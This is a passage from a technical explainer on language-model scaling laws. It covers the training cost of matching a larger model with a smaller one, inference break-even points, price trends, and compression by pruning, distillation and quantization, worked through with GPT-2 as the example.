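The two formulas start from different optimal models, but in both, the first halving of model size requires little extra text and the second requires much more. To keep the loss the same, the data term must fall by about 29% for the first halving and by another 36% of its original value for the second. Halving what remains of the data term always takes nearly seven times as much text.

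### The smallest size that can reach the loss

More text can remove the data term and nothing else. Once the smaller model's parameter term is as large as the original's whole reducible loss, no amount of text is enough. Setting the right-hand side of step 3 to zero gives the smallest possible size:

k = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α) ≈ 0.146

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model smaller than about 15% of the compute-optimal size can't match the compute-optimal model's loss. Under the Kaplan formula the limit is 29%, because Kaplan and colleagues' compute-efficient models stop training about 10% above the loss they would eventually reach, and cutting a model to 29% of its size raises that eventual loss by the same 10%.

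The exact limit is uncertain. With DeepMind's original constants, it is about 10% of the larger model's parameters. If both exponents are one third, as Liu and Gore argue, it is exactly one eighth. Close to the limit, tiny changes in the constants greatly change the estimated computation. Educating Silicon, a blog that also reworked the table with the corrected formula, rounded the exponents to two decimals and found that a model with 15% of the parameters would need almost 600,000 times the computation. With the unrounded exponents, the answer is about 10,000 times. Neither number is a useful forecast, but both are large enough to make training the model impractical.

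De Vries suggested a more practical limit, a "critical model size" of about 30% of the optimal size. Training a model that small to the same loss takes twice the computation according to the original constants, and 2.6 times according to the corrected ones. De Vries describes this limit as a region of diminishing returns more than a hard threshold, and suggests 40% to 60% of the optimal size for anyone who doesn't need the smallest possible model.

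These limits are shares of the compute-optimal size, but many real models were not compute-optimal. GPT-3 was trained on so little text for its size that, by the corrected formula, the shortage caused more than two thirds of its reducible loss. The smallest model that could match its loss has about 6 billion parameters, or 3% of GPT-3's size. A developer replacing an undertrained model can therefore use a much smaller one than the table suggests.

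### The price for GPT-2

OpenAI never disclosed how long it trained GPT-2, so the estimate needs an assumed starting point. A compute-optimal model with 1.5 billion parameters trains on about 33 billion tokens, according to the corrected formula.

The processor times come from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, in which Gadre and colleagues list the hours each of their models took to train on Nvidia A100 processors. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model took 690 hours at 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller models performed fewer operations per hour, about 20% fewer at 411 million parameters. The table accounts for this difference and uses a price of $3 per hour, which Erdil (2024) assumed for the newer H200 in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. All the numbers in the table are calculated.

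| Version | Text, billions of tokens | Computation | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.5 billion parameters | 33 | 1× | 880 | $2,600 |
| Half | 84 | 1.26× | 1,240 | $3,700 |
| Quarter | 600 | 4.5× | 5,000 | $15,000 |
| 6 layers, same N | up to 70 | up to 2.1× | up to 1,850 | up to $5,500 |

These figures cover one successful run and exclude the tuning runs before it. The last row assumes a gap of 0.07 nats, the largest in OpenAI's shape experiments. It also assumes that training on more text closes this gap as effectively as it closes any other.

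A model with a tenth of the parameters is missing from the table because it is below the limit. With unlimited text, its loss would still be 0.09 nats above the original's, about the same as a half-size model trained on the original 33 billion tokens. With 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 times the original's computation, the gap would be 0.16 nats, or 17% higher perplexity, compared with 46% without extra text. (Counting the embedding tables brings the tenth-size GPT-2 to 12% of the original, which is still too few.)

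The six-layer version at the original width keeps 17% of the total, just above the limit. According to the formula, it would need about 450 times as much text, or 15 trillion tokens, to reach the same loss, but under the inverse-depth law no amount of text would be enough.

GPT-2's loss would be easier to match with a smaller model if GPT-2 was trained on far fewer than the assumed 33 billion tokens. Its 40 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 9.5 billion tokens. If OpenAI went through that text only once, a model a tenth the size could reach the same loss with a little under a trillion tokens and ten times the computation used to train GPT-2. OpenAI probably made several passes, so these figures are best treated as lower bounds.

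### When the extra training pays for itself

Let T be the number of tokens the model processes over its working life, prompts included. At 2N operations per token in use and 6N in training, the total computation is

6ND + 2NT

for the original and 6(kN)(dD) + 2(kN)T for the smaller model. The two are equal when

T = 3D × (kd − 1)/(1 − k)

The numerator is the extra training compute, and the denominator is the share of running compute that the smaller model saves. For the half-size model, T is 3 × 0.26/0.5, or about 1.6 times D. A half-size GPT-2 saves as much compute as its extra training used after processing about 52 billion tokens, which takes a service that handles a billion tokens a day under two months. For a half-size version of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, the figure is 2.2 trillion.

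Counting both training and inference, a quarter-size GPT-2 trained to the same loss uses less compute than the original after processing about 460 billion tokens at inference. Since the developer could also build a half-size model, the more useful comparison is between the two smaller models, and the quarter-size one uses less compute only after about 1.3 trillion tokens.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) solved the more general problem of finding the model size and amount of training text that minimise the total for a given loss and demand. The solution has no simple formula, so they found it numerically, using DeepMind's original constants.

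| Compute-optimal model to match | Tokens processed in use | Suggested replacement | Saving in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 100 billion | 6 billion, 1.18 times the text | not given |
| 13 billion | 2 trillion | 7 billion, more text | 17% |
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 13.6 billion, 2.84 times the text | 28% |

The corrected constants raise the text multiplier in the last row slightly, to about 3.0.

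Counting operations understates the case for small models, because each operation costs more when a model is generating text. Processors usually run at 40% to 60% of their peak speed in training, but waiting for memory can hold them to about 1% when a model writes one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues therefore also minimised monetary cost, assuming 50% utilisation for training and reading prompts, 1% for generation, and a typical request of 70 prompt tokens and 215 answer tokens. On these assumptions, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model that processes 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more computation than the best alternative but costs 36% more.

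Under the same assumptions, an average token processed in use costs about 38 times as much per operation as a training token. The half-size GPT-2 would then break even after 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly 5 million requests, instead of 52 billion tokens. This estimate is at the optimistic end. Serving many users at once raises utilisation well above 1%, and Sardana and colleagues' model also allows for cheaper processors and 8-bit arithmetic in use, all of which raise the break-even point.

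The calculation also depends on a forecast of demand, because a developer has to choose the model's size before training it. Underestimating demand can cost more than overestimating it. A developer who trains the half-size model and finds no users has wasted 26% of a training budget. If demand is ten times higher than expected, a developer who chose the full-size model wastes half of everything spent on running it.

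### Evidence from heavily overtrained models

The Chinchilla experiments mostly stayed below about 100 tokens per parameter. The half-size GPT-2 above has 112 and the quarter-size one about 1,600, so these estimates are extrapolations, and their accuracy depends on whether the formula holds at higher ratios.

Gadre and colleagues rewrote the formula in terms of computation C and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. They assumed that α and β are equal, as they nearly are:

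L = E + (a × M^c + b × M^(−c)) × C^(−c)

where c is half of the common exponent. For any fixed M, the reducible loss falls at the same rate as computation grows. Overtraining only changes the multiplier in front, so on logarithmic axes the curves for different ratios are parallel lines. The lines were indeed close to parallel on all three of the team's training collections, from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. The formula also gives the price of overtraining at a fixed budget. At 32 times the best ratio, with both exponents at 0.35, the reducible loss is about 19% higher than the same computation could have achieved.

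Gadre and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. They fitted it to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one, with an 11-million-parameter model, at 320. Together these runs took 300 times less computation than the target. The prediction was off by 0.7%, which on a loss of 2.5 nats is under 0.02 nats, a fifth of the increase in loss from halving GPT-2 without extra text. This test is the closest published match to an overtrained GPT-2. The predictions were much less accurate when the team trained on filtered English text and measured loss on computer code.

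Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and the others on at most 1,000 per parameter. The loss was still falling at the end of training, and so was the error on a large set of tasks. They found no evidence for de Vries's critical size.

That conclusion is consistent with the size limit derived above. A model can keep improving indefinitely without ever reaching a particular loss, because each improvement is smaller than the last. By the corrected formula, the data term for a 150-million-parameter model is still 0.07 nats after 1.5 trillion tokens, and training on ten times as much text would lower it by 0.04 nats. The formula therefore predicts that the loss will still be falling slowly at that point. Testing the limit would require comparing the small model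 with a compute-optimal one about seven times its size.

A formula fitted to short training runs is likely to overestimate the gain from a very long one. Using the same experiments, Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to all their runs. From the constants they list, the first fit predicts that a billion-parameter model's loss will fall by about 0.47 nats when the training data grows from 20 billion to a trillion tokens, while the second predicts 0.29. The corrected Chinchilla constants give 0.27 for the same change, which suggests that they are not too optimistic here, although the training text was different. No version of the formula fitted the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs well.

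Developers routinely overtrain models. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the corrected formula, its loss should match that of a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters, for 5.5 times the training computation. Educating Silicon put the figure at 10 to 15 times, apparently because it looked up a ratio of tokens per parameter in a column that lists total tokens. To match the loss of a compute-optimal model, a model a quarter of its size needs 18 times the text, which is 71 times as many tokens per parameter.

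#### What loss doesn't capture

In Sardana and colleagues' runs, average task scores tracked loss closely across model sizes, so a smaller model trained to the same loss as a larger one seems to do about as well on average. It may still do worse on some tasks, most likely recalling facts, which depends heavily on the number of parameters. Educating Silicon cites work by Meta that found a language model can store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the full GPT-2 could hold about 375 megabytes and a model a tenth of its size about 38, and extra training can't raise that limit.

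Most models now go through further training to follow instructions or solve problems. Gadre and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit of overtraining remains after that stage, and called it an open question. A developer who plans to adapt the small model should compare it with the larger one after adapting both.

#### Running out of text

GPT-2 is a small model, and 84 billion tokens are easy to find. Matching the largest models would take far more text. If a compute-optimal model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a model half its size would need 38 trillion to reach the same loss, and one a third its size would need 94 trillion. Developers would have to repeat text or generate it with other models.

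### Better training methods

All the figures above are for a fixed training method. Because methods improve, a formula fitted in one year overstates the compute needed to reach the same loss in later years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, used more than 200 published results on standard test texts from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, progress would offset the 26% extra computation for a half-size model in under three months, and the factor of 4.5 for a quarter-size model in about a year and a half.

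If better methods preserve the balance between parameters and text, this saving in computation brings a smaller saving in parameters. The compute-optimal size for a given loss would shrink only with about the square root of the computation, halving every 16 months and falling to a tenth in about four and a half years. A model a tenth the size of the 2019 GPT-2 could then have matched it by 2024, which seems too optimistic for models this small. The trend mixes many kinds of improvement over eleven years, including architecture changes that came before GPT-2, and there is no reason to expect them all to help a 150-million-parameter model as much as a large one. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, a better training algorithm was worth about 25% more parameters, which is narrower but more solid evidence.

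Leading models shrank for a while. Erdil estimated in December 2024 that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, compared with about 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Erdil inferred these unpublished sizes from how fast the companies served the models and what they charged, and thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Models with public weights are better evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher on a combined index of benchmarks than the original GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and was about 26 times larger.

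Overtraining alone can't explain a 26-fold cut in size if GPT-4 was anywhere near compute-optimal, because it can shrink a model only to about a seventh of its compute-optimal size. Some of the difference must come from better data and methods. Erdil credits overtraining in response to rising demand, the change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's, training on text generated by other models, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Longer written reasoning gave companies another reason to shrink models, because it made faster token generation more valuable. The comparison is imperfect because it uses benchmarks rather than loss. Also, if GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, the gap in computation per token was much smaller than 26-fold.

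Erdil expected models to stop shrinking because the switch to Chinchilla's recommendations could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump again as it had in 2023. Erdil estimated about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Companies still don't disclose parameter counts, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

Small models still continued to gain on large ones. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics processor trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. Because the processor's memory limits the model's size, this is fairly direct evidence that models of a fixed size improve over time. However, the comparison does not measure loss, and some of the gain comes from training after the text-prediction stage.

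### Falling prices are not shrinking models

The fall in AI prices looks like even stronger evidence for small models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the measured decline to 2023, and coarser evidence extends it back to 2021.

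If parameters accounted for all of it, a model of any given ability would shrink 169-fold in two years, which would turn GPT-3 into a model with about a billion parameters. Nothing in the loss formulas or in the record of open models comes close to that. The price of an answer is roughly

parameters used per token × 2 × tokens per answer × cost per operation × the seller's markup

and all of these can fall. Newer processors and better serving software lower the cost per operation. A model that reasons more briefly uses fewer tokens. Competition cuts the markup, and Roodman and Bye themselves offer it as one explanation for their finding that prices fall fastest just after someone first reaches a performance level, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later. Parameters don't shrink because a rival has entered the market.

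The rate also depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for token prices at a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from about 21,000 posted prices. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year, a twofold decline that is far below 13-fold. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the models' ranking but changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the quality-adjusted decline.

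Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. A developer who replaces a large model with a small one can have the same problem. If a model half the size needs twice as many tokens to work out an answer, it saves no computation and will probably take longer to respond.

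## Shrinking a model that is already trained

A developer who has a large model can shrink it instead of training a small one from scratch. The smaller model starts with much of what the large one learned, and the only added work is repairing the damage caused by shrinking. Pruning removes parts of the trained network, quantization stores its weights at lower precision, and distillation uses its predictions to train a smaller network.

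### What each method saves

The table gives calculated savings for the largest GPT-2, stored at 16 bits per weight, when each method aims at half the size.

| Method | What changes | Memory for weights | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | Half of the single weights become zero | About 56% | Half in principle |
| 2:4 pruning | Two weights in every group of four become zero | About 56% | Half, on hardware that supports it |
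| Width pruning | Each token's vector gets shorter | About 50% | About 50% |
| Depth pruning | 24 of the 48 layers go | About 53% | About 53% |
| Distillation | A separate half-size model learns from the original | About 50% | About 50% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | Every weight keeps half its bits | 50% | 100% |

The zeros save less than half the memory because the file also has to record where the remaining weights belong. They save even less time, since an ordinary processor multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a speedup of only about 1.2 times from unstructured pruning and 1.4 times from width pruning. Depth pruning made the model more than 5 times faster, but only when 90% of it was removed.

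Quantization speeds up text generation for a single user because the processor fetches half as many bytes from memory. The number of operations stays the same.

### Deleting layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For a given block size, they deleted the block with the smallest angle between the token vectors entering and leaving it. They then "healed" the model by briefly training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Training only these matrices, with the original weights fixed at 4 bits, allowed each experiment to fit on one processor.

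Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions stayed nearly flat as layers went, then dropped to the level of guessing.

| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) | 45% to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. To check whether long answers were the problem, they also had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. That score stayed flat too, although it started at only about 43%, compared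 with 69% for direct answers.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately by how much it turned the token vectors and removed the lowest-scoring ones, without retraining. These are some of the results for a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.2% | 1.00× |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.6% | 1.08× |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.7% | 1.16× |
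| 23 | 40.78 | 43.4% | 1.19× |

Removing nine layers made perplexity five times as high but did not lower the MMLU score at all, so the cut would have seemed harmless to anyone who checked only MMLU. Removing the same share of layers from the unquantized model lowered its score on a summarization test from 19.4 to 0.7. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model has to write its answer instead of picking one from a list. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a smaller drop on the same test, from 23.5 to 17.6, with a quarter of its layers removed.

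Replacing the deleted layers with small feed-forward networks and retraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over 13 tests from 41.2 to 43.2, still below its 47.8 before the deletion. The summarization score recovered only to 4.9.

### Why a cut model is not a shallow model

Removing a quarter of Llama 2 7B's layers raised its loss by 1.02 nats. When Saunshi and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model from scratch with half its usual layers, its loss was only 0.10 nats higher than the full-depth model's. The models and test texts differ, but not by enough to explain a tenfold gap.

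The main reason is that the remaining layers receive inputs they never saw in training. In a transformer, layer i adds its result to the vector it received:

x(i+1) = x(i) + f(x(i))

If layer i − 1 is deleted, layer i receives x(i − 1) as its input, and the change affects every later layer. This does little harm if the deleted layer barely changed the vector. Deleting an early layer affects more of the layers that follow, which explains why Gromov and colleagues could remove deep layers more easily. The last layer is an exception. Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, nearly all of it because of the feed-forward part, which seems to work as part of the final scoring step.

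The averaging account of depth suggests another reason. Suppose each of 48 layers adds 1/48 of its own estimate of a needed change g. If 12 layers are deleted, the other 36 still add 1/48 each, so the total is only three quarters of g. Averaging can't remove this shortfall because it is a consistent error. In a 36-layer model trained from scratch, each layer would learn to add 1/36 of its estimate, and the model would lose only a little accuracy from having fewer estimates. If this is right, much of the damage from deleting layers occurs because the remaining layers' steps are too small, which a short round of training can correct.

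Healing seems to work mostly by repairing the connection between the layers on either side of the cut. Gromov and colleagues also tried dropping the deepest layers except the last one, without measuring angles. Before healing, the results were far worse than when they chose layers by angle, but afterwards they were nearly the same. Healing also used only a few hundred million tokens, which is too little text to have taught the model much that was new.

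So being able to delete a layer after training doesn't mean the model could have been trained without it. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that which layers looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective used to score them.

### Predicting the score after pruning

Sengupta and colleagues fitted a formula for test scores to ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, pruned by 10% to 90% in three ways and not retrained:

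score = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share removed, α sets how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects the starting level. When fitted to results from light pruning, the formula predicted the results of heavier pruning with an average error below 7%. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted constants.

| Tests | α | P₀ | Score kept at r = 25% | Score kept at r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
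| Reasoning (five multiple-choice tests) | 0.22 | 0.95 | 89% | 82% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.76 | 62% | 46% |
| Question answering (CoQA) | 2.42 | 1.45 | 72% | 27% |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.85 | 77% | 67% |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that developers can prune 60% to 70% of a model for reasoning tasks but should stay below 40% for question answering. Beyond 70% to 80%, every model scored close to chance, and they consider it infeasible to recover the lost performance. Small models fell to that level with much less pruning. OPT-1.3B, the closest to GPT-2 in size, dropped to near-random accuracy on CoQA soon after pruning passed 20%.

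These results appear to contradict Gromov and colleagues, who found knowledge robust and reasoning fragile. Most of the conflict comes from how the tests are labelled and scored. CoQA asks for free-form answers about a passage, so a broken model scores close to zero. The five "reasoning" tests offer two or four options, and guessing scores about 35% on average. OPT-1.3B starts at 53% on them. Keeping 82% of that leaves 43%, so the model has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The advice to prune reasoning models by 60% or more therefore recommends far too much pruning, at least for small models.

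The CoQA result is also weak evidence about stored facts, since the passage contains the answer. Jin and colleagues tested the two abilities separately and found that models lost the ability to recall facts before the ability to read answers from a passage.

The formula fails in several other places:

- It describes depth pruning poorly, accounting for only 20% of the variation. The method that the team used merges layers according to a plan that changes abruptly as r grows, so the damage comes in jumps.
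- It cannot describe a score that stays flat and then collapses. For CoQA on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, the fitted P₀ was 38.9. Taken literally, the score would stay above the original until about 65% of the model had gone.
- It transfers imperfectly. On newer models the error was 0.09 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average damage from halving OPT-1.3B is only about 0.17. Measuring one pruned version and adjusting P₀ usually helps, but for one width-pruning method it increased the error from 0.13 to 0.16.

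### Predicting the loss after retraining

Developers normally retrain a pruned model, so they also need to know how far its loss will recover. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *P² Law*, pruned six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and retrained them on 0.5 or 1 billion tokens. Their formula, rewritten slightly, is

L = L₀ + ρ^g × N₀^(−δ) × (a/N₀^α + b/D^β + c)

where L₀ and N₀ are the loss and size before pruning, ρ is the share removed and D is the number of retraining tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

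The exponent g is the most useful of these. In the Llama models it was 1.08 for depth pruning and 0.97 for width pruning, and in the Qwen models it was 1.17 and 1.28. The remaining damage is therefore nearly proportional to the share removed, and pruning half of a model should leave 2.0 to 2.4 times as much damage as pruning a quarter. That is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues removed at most about 35% with these two methods.

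Retraining also changes whether it is better to remove layers or narrow the network. In Men and colleagues' tests without retraining, removing layers from Llama 2 7B preserved 86% of the average score, while two methods that narrow the network preserved 69% and 73%. In Chen and colleagues' retrained models, narrowing generally worked better. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose channels differed little in measured importance, which may have made it hard to choose which ones to remove.

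Including that model also made the formula fit the width-pruned Llama models worse than simply predicting their average loss. When Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to small depth-pruned models and used it to predict the loss of larger ones, the average would again have been more accurate. The formula predicted slopes much more accurately than levels. It is therefore good for deciding when further retraining is no longer worthwhile, but poor for predicting the final loss of an untested model.

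### Separate predictions for mathematics, code and questions

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured the loss on correct answers separately for mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that require combining several facts. For mathematics and code, pruning without retraining raised the loss along a shared curve:

rise in loss = A × ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ

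Here d is the share of weights kept, so A is the rise in loss when 30% of them are removed. A depends on the model's size, its training tokens and its loss before pruning, while γ is the same for every model in the fit. Because γ is shared, a developer needs only about half as many test prunings to fit the formula. The average error on new models was 0.07 nats for mathematics and 0.10 for code in the Pythia family, and 0.02 for both in the OLMo 2 family.

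No single curve described how pruning affected question answering across models. For every model in the Pythia fit, pruning lowered the loss on answers at some densities and raised it at others. Including the model's size and training made the predictions worse. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median result of the models already tested as the prediction.

The constants don't carry over between model families. Constants fitted to Pythia gave predictions that were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats on OLMo 2. The formula also doesn't extend to half-size models, because it was fitted with 60% to 90% of the weights kept, and formulas of this kind were off by 0.6 to 4.5 nats outside the tested range. Even within that range, the plain median predicted Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters better than a regression on size and training did.

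### How distillation works

In ordinary training, the model learns from one correct token at each position. In distillation, the large model (the teacher) gives a probability for every possible token at that position, and the small model (the student) learns to match those probabilities. After "Once upon a", the student learns that "time" is nearly certain and roughly how likely each alternative is. The student gets more information per token this way, but it also picks up the teacher's mistakes.

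Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They found that the teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Their formula for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L_O))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

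L_T is the teacher's loss, and L_O is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. N and D are the student's parameters and tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The terms after the first L_T measure how badly the student imitates the teacher. A better teacher lowers L_T but is harder to imitate. The formula's prediction error was about 1% of the loss or less.

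#### When it beats ordinary training

The same study fitted a formula for ordinary training, so the two methods can be compared on the same scale. In this example, the teacher is a GPT-2-sized model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 33 billion tokens, and the student has 750 million parameters. The formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.28 nats. The table shows how much higher the student's calculated loss is than the teacher's.

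| Text for the student, billions of tokens | Distilled | Ordinary training, same text | Ordinary training, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 33 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The last column accounts for the compute used to run the teacher. For each token, training takes 6 operations per student parameter, and the teacher's predictions take 2 per teacher parameter. If the teacher is twice the student's size, the total is five thirds that of ordinary training, so an ordinary run with the same compute could use five thirds as much text.

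In this example, distillation is better up to about 45 billion tokens if the teacher's predictions are already available, but only up to about 15 billion if the developer has to compute them. Differences of 0.02 nats or less are within the formula's error. Storing the predictions for reuse would avoid computing them again, but a full list of 50,257 probabilities at two bytes each takes about 100 kilobytes per token, or 3.3 petabytes for 33 billion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping only the most probable tokens made students worse unless the students also trained on the real text.

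Their general results also show that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough text or computation, and that the amount needed grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher just for one student, ordinary training is better at every budget. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, and when the student's training run is fairly short.

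#### When a stronger teacher hurts

A better teacher usually produces a better student, but only up to a point. Busbridge and colleagues trained students of a fixed size with progressively better teachers and found that the students' loss fell and then rose, which they call the capacity gap. A stronger teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to match, and eventually this mismatch outweighs the teacher's improvement.

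The formula predicts a loss of 2.458 nats for a student with 198 million parameters after ordinary training on 256 billion tokens of text.

| Teacher's parameters, billions | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.40 | 2.466 |
| 2.4 | 2.20 | 2.434 |
| 7.75 | 2.00 | 2.457 |

This student does no better with the largest teacher than with no teacher. These calculated differences are small, but the direct measurements show the same rise. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a smaller teacher with the same loss would produce the same student.

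The half-size GPT-2 is far from this limit. With the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher and 33 billion tokens, the formula gives it a loss of 2.29, almost the same as the original model's. But with the teacher's computation included, the total would be 2.2 times the computation used to train the original. Ordinary training on more text could reach the same loss with about 1.25 times. A very strong teacher therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who is short of text or can use its predictions to train several students.

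#### Learning from text the teacher wrote

Outsiders often can't see a model's probabilities, so they have to train a student model on the text it writes. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning existing Gemma models on a teacher's answers, and the results depended heavily on how varied the answers were. Training on about 200,000 tokens by repeating a small set of answers about twelve times raised the loss on questions by 0.29 nats for the smallest student and 4.85 for the largest. Training on the same number of tokens with nine times as many different answers lowered the loss by nearly 1 nat for each student. On two other question sets, even the larger collection never produced a gain.

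### Pruning first, then distilling

The two methods can be combined, with the pruned model as the student and the original as its teacher. A teacher's probabilities help most in short training runs, and retraining after pruning is short. In the GPT-2 example above, they lowered the loss by 0.14 nats at 5 billion tokens but by only 0.01 at 33 billion. Those figures are for a student that starts from random weights, and a pruned student has less to learn.

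The best-known models made this way are the Minitron family, which Muralidharan and colleagues produced in 2024. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron and Google's Gemma and Gemini models among the cases where distillation gave lower loss and better test results than ordinary training. They also cite one 2024 study that found the opposite.

Gromov and colleagues proposed but did not test a more targeted version for deleted layers. During healing, an extra term in the training objective would push the vector entering the first layer after the cut towards the one that layer received in the original model. This would address the mismatch directly, but both models would have to fit in memory at once.

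### Fewer bits per weight

The simplest form of quantization divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. Each removed bit doubles the step size and quadruples the average squared rounding error. The largest weight in the group sets the range, so one unusually large value makes the steps coarse for all the others. Smaller groups limit this effect, but each group needs its own stored scale. A 16-bit scale adds 0.5 bits per weight in groups of 32 and 0.03 bits per weight in groups of 512.

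Cheng and colleagues found that rounding did large damage to Pythia models at 3 bits, but the damage dropped sharply at 4 bits and stayed small above that. Larger groups increased the damage at 3 bits but made little difference at 4 and 5 bits. The median damage for each setting predicted the damage to new models about as well as any formula. In Men and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 45.4% to 44.9% and saved three quarters of the memory. Deleting 27% of the model's layers lowered the score to 44.0% and saved much less memory.

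When Men and colleagues both rounded a model's weights and deleted layers, its MMLU score fell by more than the two separate losses combined, which total 1.9 points. It fell 3.0 points to 42.4% when they rounded first, and 4.2 points to 41.2% when they deleted layers first. They nonetheless call the two methods independent of each other.

Rounding a model's weights can do more harm if the model was heavily trained. Kumar and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2025) that, for a model of a given size, the added loss grows with the amount of training text. This is probably because many weights in a lightly trained model can change a little without affecting its predictions. Longer training fits finer distinctions, which depend on more exact values. Gromov and colleagues hypothesize that something similar explains why smaller Llama 2 models tolerated fewer deleted layers, since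 all sizes were trained on about the same amount of text and the small ones therefore had more text per parameter.

A half-size GPT-2 that requires 84 billion tokens to match the original's loss is trained on about five times as much text per parameter, so rounding its weights to 4 bits will probably degrade it more. A developer who plans to quantize should compare the two models after rounding.

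### Halving GPT-2 by each method

The last table compares the options, again for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 33 billion training tokens and a loss of 2.28 nats. Computation is shown as a share of that used to train the original model, and includes running the teacher. All the figures are calculated.

| Method | Computation | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Train a half-size model on the same text | 0.50× | 0.08 |
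| Train a half-size model on 84 to 97 billion tokens | 1.3× to 1.5× | 0 |
| Distil on 15 billion tokens | 0.38× | 0.10 |
| Distil on 33 billion tokens | 0.83× | 0.07 |
| Prune half, with a very brief repair | close to 0 | about 1.4 |
| Prune half and retrain on 1 billion tokens | 0.015× | probably 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Quantize from 16 to 8 bits | close to 0 | close to 0 |

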